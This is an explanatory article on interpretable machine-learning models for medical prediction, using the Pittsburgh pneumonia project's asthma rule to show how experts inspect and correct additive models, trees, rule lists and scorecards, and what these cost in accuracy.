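# Interpretable models that experts can inspect and correct, and what they cost in accuracy

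## Why a hospital project rejected its most accurate model

An interpretable model is a predictive model whose workings a person can read, such as a list of if-then rules, a table of points to add up, or a set of curves, one for each piece of information about a case. An expert can read the model, notice a nonsensical or unsafe rule, and remove it. A black box, such as a large neural network, is a model so complex that a person can't follow how it reaches a prediction. Black boxes have often been somewhat more accurate in tests, so anyone building a model for a hospital or a bank may have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a model that experts can read and correct. A group of researchers in Pittsburgh faced that decision in the 1990s over a model of pneumonia.

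### Predicting who could safely stay at home

The Cost-Effective Health-Care project brought together pneumonia specialists and machine-learning researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. It aimed to identify patients with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital) whom doctors could safely treat at home, as Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues explained in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). This could save a lot of money. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues put the 1994 cost of a hospital case at $7,517 and the cost of a home-treated case at $421 at most. The team wanted a model that would very rarely send the wrong patient home. Ideally, it would use only a few findings and be simple enough for a doctor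 to work out on paper.

The main dataset covered 14,199 adults whom 78 American hospitals had treated as inpatients in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. The researchers had 46 features (inputs to a model) for each patient, such as age, heart rate and history of asthma. They used a random 70% of the patients (9,847) as training data, from which each method learned its model, and the other 4,352 as test data. A model can do well on cases it has already seen by memorising them, so only its score on unseen cases indicates how it will do with new patients.

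Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on these patients in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. Logistic regression, the standard statistical tool in medicine, gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. A rule learner searched for if-then statements, such as "if a patient is under 23 and has blood oxygen above a certain level, the patient will survive". A nearest-neighbour method found the 400 most similar past patients and counted how many had died. The other five were a simple Bayesian classifier, a tree that sorts patients into groups, two methods that map which findings depend on which, and a neural network with about 600 adjustable numbers.

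The researchers judged each model by the death rate among the patients it classified as likely survivors. With each of the eight models, when about 30% of patients were classified this way, fewer than 1.5% of them died. At every share the researchers examined, from 10% to 60% of patients, the eight death rates were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers calculated that a future study would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to reliably distinguish logistic regression from one of the other models.

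### How large the network's lead was

The figures that people usually quote from the project use a different measure, AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, reported that the neural network reached 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, and that it led by only about 0.02 on the 14,199 inpatients. (Rich Caruana had helped to train the project's models as a graduate student.)

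The wide gap matches results that Cooper and colleagues published in 2005 from a smaller group of 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax. Some had stayed in hospital and some had gone home. The models predicted a "dire outcome": death within 30 days, admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest or shock, or a severe complication. A reader of the 2015 account would suppose that they predicted only death. Of the 686 test patients, 79 had a dire outcome, and 34 of those died.

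AUC measures how often a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who had a dire outcome than to one who didn't. The 79 patients with a dire outcome and the 607 without make 47,953 possible pairs. The network, with an AUC of 0.863, ranked about 41,400 of them correctly, and logistic regression, at 0.774, about 37,100.

It would be a mistake, though, to read the whole difference as the price of a readable model. The AUCs look like this as the number of training patients grows:

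| Model | 400 patients | 800 | 1,200 | 1,601 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (best version) | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Rule learner | 0.814 | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Simple Bayesian classifier | 0.843 | 0.850 | 0.854 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.829 | 0.828 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression oddly got worse when it was trained on more patients, and Cooper and colleagues suggested that their method of choosing its variables might be the reason. With 1,200 training patients, its AUC was about 0.04 below the network's. The rule learner produced 35 rules that a person could read, and its AUC of 0.851 was not statistically significantly different from the network's. Both models are readable, but on the same patients logistic regression's AUC was 0.09 below the network's, while the rule learner's was 0.01 below.

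### The asthma rule

On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner produced the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalled that the project's doctors, when shown the rule, said the pattern was probably real. They consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so they would have expected most such patients to go straight into hospital, possibly into intensive care. People with asthma also tend to watch their breathing and probably seek help sooner. Early and aggressive treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than patients without asthma.

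The data reflected patients' risk after treatment, but the project needed to know their risk before anyone had decided how to treat them. A model that scored asthmatic patients as low-risk would have recommended sending them home, without the care that had kept such patients alive.

The researchers had anticipated the general problem. Ambrosino and colleagues, and two years later Cooper and colleagues, stated that their models assumed a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They needed this assumption because their main dataset contained only inpatients, and the ideal experiment, randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, would have been unethical. The assumption fails for patients with asthma.

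A larger test set would not have exposed the fault. Patients in the test data had received the same kind of care as patients in the training data, so a model that treats asthma as protective ranks them by risk more accurately and has a higher AUC. That pattern is wrong for deciding who gets the care but, as Caruana points out, an insurer that wants to forecast deaths among patients who get the usual care should keep it.

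In 2005, Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network's advice in American emergency departments might save about $1.5 billion a year. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of the test patients, five of whom (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent 280 home, five of whom (1.8%) had a dire outcome. But doctors had kept 132 of the 394 patients in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this and called the estimate preliminary.

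### Changing one weight

Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, according to Caruana and colleagues, but there the repair was simple. To see why, one needs the scale on which the model works, which many other interpretable models share. Logistic regression computes a risk score *s* by adding up contributions:

*s* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a feature, each *b* attached to it is a weight learned from the training data, and *b*₀ is a starting value. The score is in log odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. To turn a score back into a probability, the model computes

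*p* = *e*ˢ / (1 + *e*ˢ)

Each extra point of score multiplies the odds of death by *e*, or about 2.7, but how much it changes the probability depends on the patient's starting risk. A patient with an 11% risk of death, roughly the average among the inpatients, has odds of 0.11/0.89, or 0.124. One more point raises the odds to 0.336, which is a probability of 25%, and one point fewer lowers the probability to about 4%. For a patient who starts at 50%, one more point raises the probability to 73%.

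Now suppose that asthma had a weight of −0.5 (an invented figure). A patient whose predicted risk was 11% without asthma would have a predicted risk of 7% with it. Anyone reading the list of weights can see the minus sign. A doctor can set the weight to zero so that asthma doesn't affect the prediction, or make it positive so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The other weights can stay as they are.

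### The faults nobody could see

The neural network had no such line to edit. The best version in the 2005 study averaged the predictions of ten networks with 15,104 weights each, and each feature's influence was spread across hundreds of those weights. Nobody had confirmed that the network treated asthma as protective. The team presumed it had learned this pattern because a less accurate method had found it in the data.

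Even so, the team could have dealt with asthma. Caruana and colleagues list three ways: retrain the network without asthmatic patients, remove the asthma feature, or relabel the asthmatic patients in the training data as if they had died. They concede that relabelling confuses care with death. The team rejected the network because nobody could tell what else in it might need fixing, and they are explicit that the asthma fault was not the reason. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, may also receive aggressive treatment that lowers their risk. A network trained on their records might then recommend not admitting pregnant women, and no one would find out until it had done harm. In the slides for another talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) asked which other bad patterns the rule learner had missed. There were probably some, since a 2015 additive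 model of the same inpatients found that a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk.

So the project went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) also uses data on the 14,199 inpatients to derive a simple, readable rule for doctors, which sorts patients into five classes by their risk of dying within 30 days.

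The team could not have corrected the network by editing a post hoc explanation of it. Such an explanation is an approximate account of a black box that researchers produce after training it. It may be a list of the features that counted most in one patient's prediction, or a simple model that imitates the network's outputs. It might well have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. But it can omit a pattern that the network relies on, and editing it doesn't change the network's predictions. With an interpretable model, experts read the actual rules that produce the predictions, so they can change the predictions by correcting those rules.

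The Pittsburgh researchers had less evidence about the network than a post hoc explanation would have given them. Their clue came from a different model trained on the same patients, and finding it was partly luck. The 35 rules in the 2005 study used 22 variables, and asthma was not among them, so a team that read only those rules would have had no warning.

The asthma rule and the decision to reject the network come from accounts that Caruana gave about twenty years later. The project papers of 1995, 1997 and 2005 list asthma as an input but mention neither the rule nor the decision, and the 2005 paper recommends pursuing the most accurate model possible. The closest they come to the later argument is a remark by Cooper and colleagues in 1997 that the network's black-box nature was a weakness, because it was hard to see what the network had learned or to add medical knowledge that the data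 lacked. Caruana's accounts are first-hand and agree on the reason for the decision, but some details differ. The 2015 version states as fact that asthmatic patients usually went directly to intensive care, while in the 2017 talk the doctors say only that this was "probably" so. The introduction to an interview with Caruana in the North Carolina Medical Journal leaves out both intensive care and the rule learner, and attributes the asthma finding to "other similar models".

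The asthma rule was also easy to spot. As Caruana remarks, nobody needs a medical background to question it. Can experts reliably find less obvious bad rules and fix them without breaking something else? And how much accuracy does a hospital, or anyone else, give up by insisting on a model that experts can inspect and correct?

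## How models with readable rules are built

The form of a model's rules affects how easily an expert can find and fix a bad one. Most interpretable models for tables of data use curves whose values are added together, trees or lists of if-then rules, or scorecards of whole-number points. Each form makes some patterns easy to read and leaves others out.

### Adding up curves

The Pittsburgh team could repair logistic regression by changing one weight. But a single weight can only make the predicted risk rise or fall steadily as a feature increases, and many medical measurements don't relate to risk that way. For example, when Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the project's inpatients in 2015, they found that risk was low for body temperatures between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher below 36°C and much higher above 40.5°C.

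In the 1990s the project's doctors had got round this by cutting measurements into ranges by hand. Age, for example, became ten yes-or-no features, from 18–39 up to 89 and over. A generalized additive model (GAM) learns the shape from the data instead. It replaces each weight with a curve, called a shape function:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

E[*y*] is the average outcome the model predicts for cases with these features. For an outcome such as death, it is the probability of death. The link function *g* converts it to a scale on which the features' contributions add up, such as log odds for a probability. For a quantity such as a price, *g* usually changes nothing. The baseline is *b*₀, and each *f* is the curve for one feature. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

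An expert reads a GAM by looking at one graph per feature. In the 2015 pneumonia model, the age curve was flat at −0.27 up to about age 50, reached zero at 70 and rose to +0.35 by 86. A doctor can judge whether this curve makes sense without looking at any other graph, because in a GAM being 86 adds the same amount to everyone's score.

That is also what limits a GAM. Among patients without cancer, risk rose with age, as one would expect. Among patients with cancer, it was highest for the youngest. One age curve can't show both patterns, so Caruana and colleagues used a GA2M, which adds terms for selected pairs of features:

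*g*(E[*y*]) = *b*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The first sum covers the single features and the second covers the chosen pairs. Each pair term can be drawn as a heat map, a grid with one feature along each side and colours showing the risk score. A GA2M still can't express a pattern that depends on three features at once, such as an effect of age that differs between men with cancer and women with cancer.

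### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

Statisticians have fitted GAMs since the 1980s, traditionally with smooth curves called splines and a procedure called backfitting. Backfitting cycles repeatedly through the features, refitting each one's curve from scratch to whatever the other curves leave unexplained. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that smooth curves can miss sharp jumps in the data.

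The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as free software, builds its curves gradually from many tiny decision trees. With the default settings that InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page lists, it works like this for a yes-or-no outcome such as death:

1. The program divides each feature into ranges, up to 1,024 of them, and starts every curve flat at zero.
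2. For each training patient it computes the residual, which is the actual outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) minus the predicted probability.
3. It takes one feature, say age, and fits a small tree to the residuals using that feature alone. The tree has two leaves, so it makes a single cut. It might find that patients over 67 died more often than predicted, and propose adding 0.4 to their scores and subtracting 0.2 from everyone else's (invented figures).
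4. It multiplies this correction by a learning rate of 0.015. The age curve therefore rises by only 0.006 above 67 and falls by 0.003 below.
5. It updates the residuals and does the same for the next feature. After the last feature it returns to the first.

The program sets aside 15% of the training cases and stops when its predictions for them have not improved for 100 rounds. In 2019, Nori and colleagues recommended up to 5,000 rounds for the best results.

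The small steps matter when features overlap. Older patients tend to have more diseases, so age and the number of diseases can account for some of the same deaths. If the program took large steps, it would attribute most of those deaths to whichever feature came first. It instead takes tiny steps on each feature in turn, so the order hardly matters.

By the end of training, the model has thousands of small trees for age. Each tree depends on age alone, so the program can store their sum as a single table with one score for each age range. To make a prediction, it looks up one score per feature and adds them. The graph that an expert inspects is a plot of the age table, so it shows exactly how the model uses age.

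The program no longer takes the features strictly in turn. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page, the default procedure has included greedy steps since February 2024, which update whichever feature is expected to improve the model most. The model is still a sum of separate curves. Greedy steps can make it more accurate, but they can also change the curves, so two versions of the software may show an expert different graphs of the same data. Users can switch the greedy steps off.

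The program also uses bagging, which means it repeats the fit on different random selections of the training patients, 14 to 16 times by default. The final curve is the average of the repeats, and the spread between them gives error bars. Caruana and colleagues used 100 repeats for the pneumonia model and drew the error bars at one standard deviation. The researchers suspected that a dip in their age curve above 100, which would suggest lower risk for the very oldest patients, wasn't real. Few patients were that old, and the error bars there were wide.

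After fitting the single-feature curves, the program looks for pairs of features that help explain the residuals. If young patients with cancer die more often than the age and cancer curves together predict, the residuals for that group will tend to be positive, and the pair of age and cancer will rank high. The pneumonia data had 46 features and so 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues ranked them all and kept ten, a number they chose by cross-validation, which means fitting models with different numbers of pairs to one part of the training data and checking which model best predicts the rest.

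The result had 56 graphs, few enough for a doctor to go through one by one. Today's default for yes-or-no outcomes is three pairs per feature, which would produce 184 graphs on the same data, 138 of them heat maps. InterpretML's documentation recommends choosing the number of pairs mainly for readability, since adding pairs tends to improve accuracy but makes the model harder to read. It suggests starting with more pairs than wanted and dropping the least important.

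### Why each term averages zero

Different sets of curves can produce the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues note that adding any constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged. An asthma curve could therefore sit well above zero, and seem to raise everyone's risk, only because another curve sat too low.

To prevent this, the software centres every term so that its average over the training patients is zero. In an invented example, a fifth of patients have asthma, and the fitted term is −0.25 for them and 0 for everyone else, so its average is −0.05. The software subtracts this average from the term and adds it to the baseline. The term becomes −0.20 for patients with asthma and +0.05 for everyone else. Every prediction stays the same, but a positive score now means that the feature puts a patient at higher risk than average, and a negative score means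 lower risk.

Here is how such a model would score an 86-year-old patient who has asthma and a high level of urea in the blood, which can be a sign of kidney damage or heart failure:

| Term | Contribution to the risk score | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | log odds of a 10% death rate |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | age curve of the 2015 model |
| High blood urea | +0.30 | invented |
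| Asthma | −0.20 | invented |
| Total | −1.747 | |

If all the other terms contribute zero, the predicted probability of death is *e*^(−1.747) / (1 + *e*^(−1.747)), or 14.8%. A doctor can see that age and urea raised the risk above 10% and that asthma offset part of the increase. Removing the asthma term would change the total to −1.547 and the probability to 17.6%, and would leave the other rows of the table unchanged.

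Deleting a centred term also leaves the average score across the training patients unchanged, because its contributions average zero. Caruana and colleagues call this property modularity, and write that a user can remove any graph without introducing bias. This is exactly true of the scores but only roughly true of the probabilities, because equal changes in score don't produce equal changes in probability. If asthma were the only difference between patients in the invented example, deleting its term would lower the average predicted probability from 10.04% to 10.00%. Deleting a term with larger scores would change the average more.

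Centring doesn't remove every ambiguity. Suppose a hospital records both asthma and inhaler use. The model could put the apparent protective effect in either term, or split it between them, and make nearly the same predictions. This is an example of concurvity, in which a combination of other features' curves can approximate one feature's curve. A doctor who deleted only the asthma term might leave part of the bad rule in place.

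### Four thousand graphs

Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA2M to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. The training data had 3,956 features for each of about 196,000 patients, and the final model had 4,456 terms. Each term is as readable as the age curve, but a doctor who spent one minute on each would need 74 hours to read them all.

The researchers instead explained predictions one patient at a time, sorting the model's terms by how much each raised that patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top terms were counts of earlier hospital stays, with 40 in total and 19 in the past year. They found that fewer than 100 terms usually mattered for any one patient.

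This is a good way to check a single prediction but a poor way to search the whole model for bad rules, because a rule about an uncommon condition will only show up if someone looks at a patient who has it. One could also sort the terms by their importance to the whole model, for example by how much AUC falls without each one, but a rule that affects few patients will rank low there too. Caruana and colleagues favour combining several measures, including the largest contribution that a term can make for any patient, which would help to find rules that matter a great deal to a few people.

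### Trees and rule lists

Other methods keep the model small from the start by penalising its size. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the general approach as minimising the model's average error plus a penalty for being hard to understand. For a decision tree, the penalty is usually a fixed amount for each leaf.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the prediction. A doctor can follow any patient's path from the top, and can see the whole model if the tree is small. Trees are good at representing complicated combinations of factors. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a condition that affects women with high blood pressure and congenital heart failure, and men with high blood pressure who have had a stroke or are over 70. A small tree can express this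 combination exactly, which a GA2M can't do.

The standard way to grow a decision tree, used by the 1984 method CART (classification and regression trees), is greedy. The program tries every possible first question and picks the one that best separates the outcomes. It then repeats this within each of the two resulting groups, and within the groups those produce. Afterwards it prunes branches that add little, but it never goes back to replace a bad question near the top.

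The best first question can look useless on its own. Suppose patients die if they take exactly one of two drugs, and survive if they take both or neither. If half of the patients take each drug, independently of the other, then splitting them by either drug gives two groups with the same death rate. A greedy program would therefore score both splits as useless, although a tree with four leaves that splits on both drugs would predict every case correctly.

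GOSDT (generalized optimal sparse decision trees), which Rudin helped to develop, searches for the tree that minimises

average error + *C* × number of leaves

The user chooses *C*. If it is 0.01, an extra leaf has to improve accuracy by more than one percentage point to be worth adding. Rudin and colleagues compare the two methods on a classic test dataset called Monk 2:

| Method | Leaves | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
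|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 16 | 75.7% | 69.4% |
| GOSDT | 9 | 81.1% | 73.2% |

The greedy tree is larger and less accurate. This result comes from one artificial dataset that suits the argument, so it shows that greedy methods can fail badly, but not how often.

Finding the best tree is an NP-complete problem, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. GOSDT uses branch and bound, which rules out large groups of trees without examining each one. It compares trees by their penalized error, which is the error rate on the training cases plus *C* for each leaf. If *C* is 0.01, for example, the nine-leaf tree, which gets 18.9% of the training cases wrong, has a penalized error of 0.189 + 0.09, or 0.279. Any tree with 28 or more leaves has a penalized error of at least 0.28 even if it makes no mistakes, so the program can discard all such trees at once. It computes similar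 lower limits for partly built trees, and drops a partial tree if no completed version could beat the best tree found so far. When no trees are left to check, the program has proved that its tree is the best.

The proof shows only that the tree is the best one for the training data, the chosen *C* and the yes-or-no questions available to the program. An optimal tree may still not be sensible. One built for the Pittsburgh inpatients might well include the asthma rule, since that rule fits the data.

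The search is also slow. Rudin and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best methods needed up to about ten minutes for thousands of cases with tens of yes-or-no features, and that the time often grew exponentially with the number of features. Measurements such as age slow the search further because the user must first turn each one into yes-or-no questions. Ages in the pneumonia data ran from 18 to 106, so age alone could supply up to 88 cut-offs. Offering the program only a few cut-offs saves time but may miss the best tree. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues still found in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) that methods which explicitly optimise for small models take significantly longer to train.

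A tree with nine leaves can give only nine different predictions, so it represents a gradual rise in risk as a few abrupt steps. Trees also have trouble with many small influences that add up, because each one needs more branches. And they are less modular than GAMs, because if a doctor changes the first question, every path below it changes.

A rule list is a tree that branches only to one side. For example, a list might predict high risk if the patient has cancer; otherwise, high risk if the breathing rate is above 28; otherwise, low risk. The program tries the rules in order and uses the first that fits. The second rule therefore applies only to patients without cancer, and anyone who reads or edits a rule far down a long list has to keep all the earlier ones in mind. CORELS, a method by Elaine Angelino and colleagues, finds provably optimal rule lists much as GOSDT finds trees, but penalizes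 each rule instead of each leaf. Some methods also require the predicted risk to fall from each rule to the next, so that a doctor can identify the most urgent patients with the fewest questions.

### Scorecards

A scorecard is small enough to use without a computer. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for deciding who should go to a clinic for a sleep apnoea test (sleep apnoea interrupts breathing during sleep):

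| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

Anyone with a total above 1 should have the test. A 65-year-old woman with a body mass index of 32 and normal blood pressure has 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 points, so she doesn't need it. If she develops high blood pressure, her total rises to 4 and she should be tested. Whole numbers make it easy to work out in one's head how such a change affects the result. Other scorecards come with a table that converts the total into a probability.

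Mathematically, a scorecard is a GAM whose curves are flat except for a few whole-number steps. This makes it very readable but rather crude. For example, a scorecard might add four points when a person turns 60 and none for any later birthday. High blood pressure also counts the same for women and men unless someone adds a separate line for that combination.

Criminal justice officials were using scorecards by the 1920s, and doctors now have many. Experts wrote some of them without data. For others, researchers fitted a logistic regression and rounded its weights to whole numbers, which can make the model much less accurate. Rudin and colleagues give the example of weights of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.25, followed by many more small values. Rounding turns the first two into 5 and 6 and all the small ones into zero. If a patient has twenty of the risk factors with small weights, at about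 0.25 each, the rounded model leaves out 5 points, nearly as much as the first feature contributes.

RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin published in 2019, searches directly for the best whole numbers. It minimises the error of the predicted probabilities plus a penalty for every feature that gets any points, and it allows only small whole numbers, for example from −10 to 10. With ten features and 21 possible values for each, there are about 17 trillion possible scorecards. As with optimal trees, the program computes limits that let it rule out most of them without evaluating them. The user can also add requirements that rounding by hand could easily break, for instance that the scorecard use age, or that it wrongly flag no more than 20% of people without the condition.

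Researchers have used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, a scorecard that helps intensive care doctors decide how to treat patients. In 2021 RiskSLIM could handle thousands of cases and tens of features within an hour, which is a long wait for a doctor who wants to change a requirement and try again. FasterRisk, a 2022 method from Rudin's group, skips the proof that its scorecard is optimal so that it can run faster.

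A model can also be too simple for experts to accept. Rudin and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argued that people resist very simple accounts of complex matters. They suggest that a lender deciding on a loan might prefer several small models, such as one for credit history and another for past defaults, whose results feed into a larger one.

### Designs from 2026 that relax additivity

A GA2M is more flexible than a GAM, but an expert can no longer read a feature's whole effect from one graph. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates this with predictions of hourly bicycle rentals. Rentals peak at commuting times on working days and have one broad peak around midday on days off. A GAM averages the two patterns into a misleading curve. The GA2M had one curve and seven heat maps that involved the hour, so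 a reader had to combine eight graphs to work out how 8 am affects rentals. Even then there is no unique answer, because each heat map shows the joint effect of two features.

The paper's alternative is the conditionally additive local model (CALM), which gives a feature several curves and uses simple conditions to choose between them. Here the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. By default, a feature can have up to four curves, each with up to two conditions. The model can therefore express some three-way patterns that a GA2M can't, such as an hourly pattern that applies only to working days in the second year.

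To fit a CALM, the program first trains a black box, which it uses only to find which features change each other's effects. It then grows a small decision tree for each affected feature to separate the cases that need different curves, and keeps the trees that help most. Finally, it fits the curves to the original data by boosting. The program centres each feature's curves together, so that they average zero as a group. Centring each curve separately would erase the overall difference between the groups of cases, such as working days and days off.

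The drawback is that some effects of a feature don't appear on its own graph. In the bicycle model, temperature has one curve for hours up to 6 am and another from 7 am. Moving the hour from 6 to 7 also switches the temperature curve, so the prediction jumps by more than the hour's graph shows. The graph marks such places with a dotted line and an arrow for the direction of the jump. A feature that depends on many others would have many curves and dotted lines, which the paper acknowledges would make its graph harder to read.

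On 24 datasets, CALMs added about eight curves to a plain GAM on average, while EBMs with pairs added 14 or 15 heat maps but were often more accurate. The authors also asked 25 people how the bicycle prediction would change with the hour. Even with CALM's curves, people answered only 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% with the GA2M's graphs. Among the 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, the scores were 65% and 31%. The study was small, the authors didn't balance the order in which people saw the two models, and the questions were the kind CALM is designed to answer.

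*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) relaxes additivity in a way that loses much more readability. Its basic model is a GAM made of simple flags. When the task is to sort cases into classes, each measurement has at most one low and one high cut-off. In data on a liver disease, one flag marked patients whose bilirubin, a substance that builds up when the liver fails, was at least 5.94 mg/dL. Of those patients, 58% were at the most advanced stage, compared with 35% overall. Users who want more accuracy can pass the flags to a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that predict jointly. An expert can still check whether each flag is sensible, but can't follow how the forest combines them. Zhao and Welsch accept that this version can no longer be fully read as an additive model.

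Koike (2026), in *BAM*, instead restricts the GA2M. He argues that the heat maps in ordinary GA2Ms are already so irregular that experts can't check them against what they know. In his bivariate additive model, every term is a single smooth hill or valley over two features. A model of who survived the Titanic needed only three terms: a hill for women in first class, a valley for adults in third class, and a smaller hill for women travelling without a spouse or siblings. A historian could check each one quickly. But Koike bases his case for readability on comparing such pictures, and he didn't test whether people read them more accurately than ordinary heat maps.

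## How experts find rules that should not be there

To inspect an additive model, an expert reads its graphs one at a time and checks whether each shape makes sense. Caruana and colleagues would show doctors the graphs in one scrollable list. If there were no more than about 50, they would put them in an order doctors already know, such as patient history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. They would start a longer list with the graphs of the terms that most affect the predictions.

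Every graph has the same vertical scale, so a doctor can easily see that a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the risk score, while being 86 adds about a third of a point. Each curve has error bars, and a histogram under it shows how many patients had each value. The doctor also gets links to pages that explain how hospitals measure the feature and what range is normal.

Experts can approve many graphs quickly. In the 2015 pneumonia model, risk was low at 20 to 28 breaths a minute and rose steeply from 28 to 60. A doctor would expect this shape, since a healthy adult takes 16 to 20 breaths a minute. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana describes investigating a graph that looks wrong as detective work for data scientists and domain experts together. Both are needed because a doctor can recognize a medically odd shape but may not know how the hospital's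 computer records a missing test.

The pneumonia model contained several kinds of fault.

### Illnesses that seem to protect patients

Asthma lowered the predicted risk in the 2015 model, as it had in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and Caruana's slides also list heart disease and an obstructed airway. A doctor can spot these faults from the direction of the effect alone, because each condition is a reason to worry about someone with pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with the other conditions, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care. They wanted further investigation before anyone edited the terms.

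The negative score for lung disease could also be offsetting another part of the model. The data include a count of each patient's diseases, which has its own curve. If that curve overstates the danger of lung disease, the negative score could compensate, and the model might not rate these patients as safer overall. To check, one could compare the predictions for two patients who are identical except that one has lung disease and therefore a count that is higher by one. Records of how soon patients with and without lung disease received antibiotics or intensive care would test the treatment explanation more directly.

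A surprising pattern can also be correct. Caruana and colleagues attribute the high risk of the youngest cancer patients to childhood cancers that doctors had not cured by the time the patient turned 18. In their model of hospital readmission, a few recent outpatient visits raised the risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many patients with that many visits are on dialysis and come to the hospital once or twice a week for regular care, so an expert who edited out the drop in risk would remove a real pattern.

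### Zeros that stand for missing values

The heart rate graph showed high risk at 10 to 30 beats a minute and at 125 to 200, with little change in between. The histogram shows that the graph had this shape because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and none had one between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the data had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and entered zero. If a hospital started to enter real heart rates, the model would score most of its patients using the curve from 40 to 120, which is based on no patient data.

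Zeros can also carry information. Most patients had a zero for blood urea, and the model gave them a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues took this as a sign that doctors don't usually order the test for patients who look healthy. The pattern helps prediction only as long as doctors keep ordering tests the same way.

Some data analysts fill gaps with the average value instead. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from the records of 24,508 intensive care patients. One feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and the risk curve dropped sharply at 332, the average that someone had entered for every patient without a measurement. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, so many low-risk patients had a value of exactly 332.

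*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) proposes a way to expose this fault. Before training, the analyst adds a large number to every filled-in value, so the graph shows separate curves for measured and filled-in values. For the first model, Caruana recommends giving missing values their own code instead of filling them in.

Other recording errors don't produce odd values. The Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, runs from 3 (completely unresponsive) to 15 (responsive). Staff can't score a heavily sedated patient accurately and should record that, but according to *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024), some enter 3 and others 15. Both are valid scores, so the curve might look normal. An expert would have to know how the particular unit scores sedated patients to suspect an error.

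### Jumps at particular ages

The age curve rose abruptly at 67 and again at 86. The body doesn't usually change suddenly at a particular age, so a doctor would look for a cause in how people live or how hospitals treat them. The error bars around 67 were fairly narrow, which suggests the jump there was real. Caruana and colleagues point out that many patients would have retired at about 65, which may have changed their activity, health insurance and willingness to seek care early.

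The error bars were wider at the jump at age 86. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps unintentionally, or the jump may be an accident of the model. Caruana and colleagues suggest training the model on another sample of patients to see whether the jump persists.

Caruana says in his slides that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human decisions or policies. In the intensive care data, Chang and colleagues found that the risk of death dipped at systolic blood pressures of about 175, 200 and 225. Doctors use these values as treatment thresholds, so patients just above one may receive more aggressive care than patients just below it. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations and real patient data to show how such thresholds can produce jumps and reversals in mortality risk,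 and finds that these anomalies persist despite advances in medicine.

But a model built from trees can also produce a jump where the true relationship is smooth. Chang and colleagues kept the intensive care patients' measurements and generated new outcomes from a smooth blood pressure curve. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, two of the values where the researchers had seen the effect of treatment in the real data. So an expert who finds a jump at a treatment threshold should check the treatment records before attributing it to treatment.

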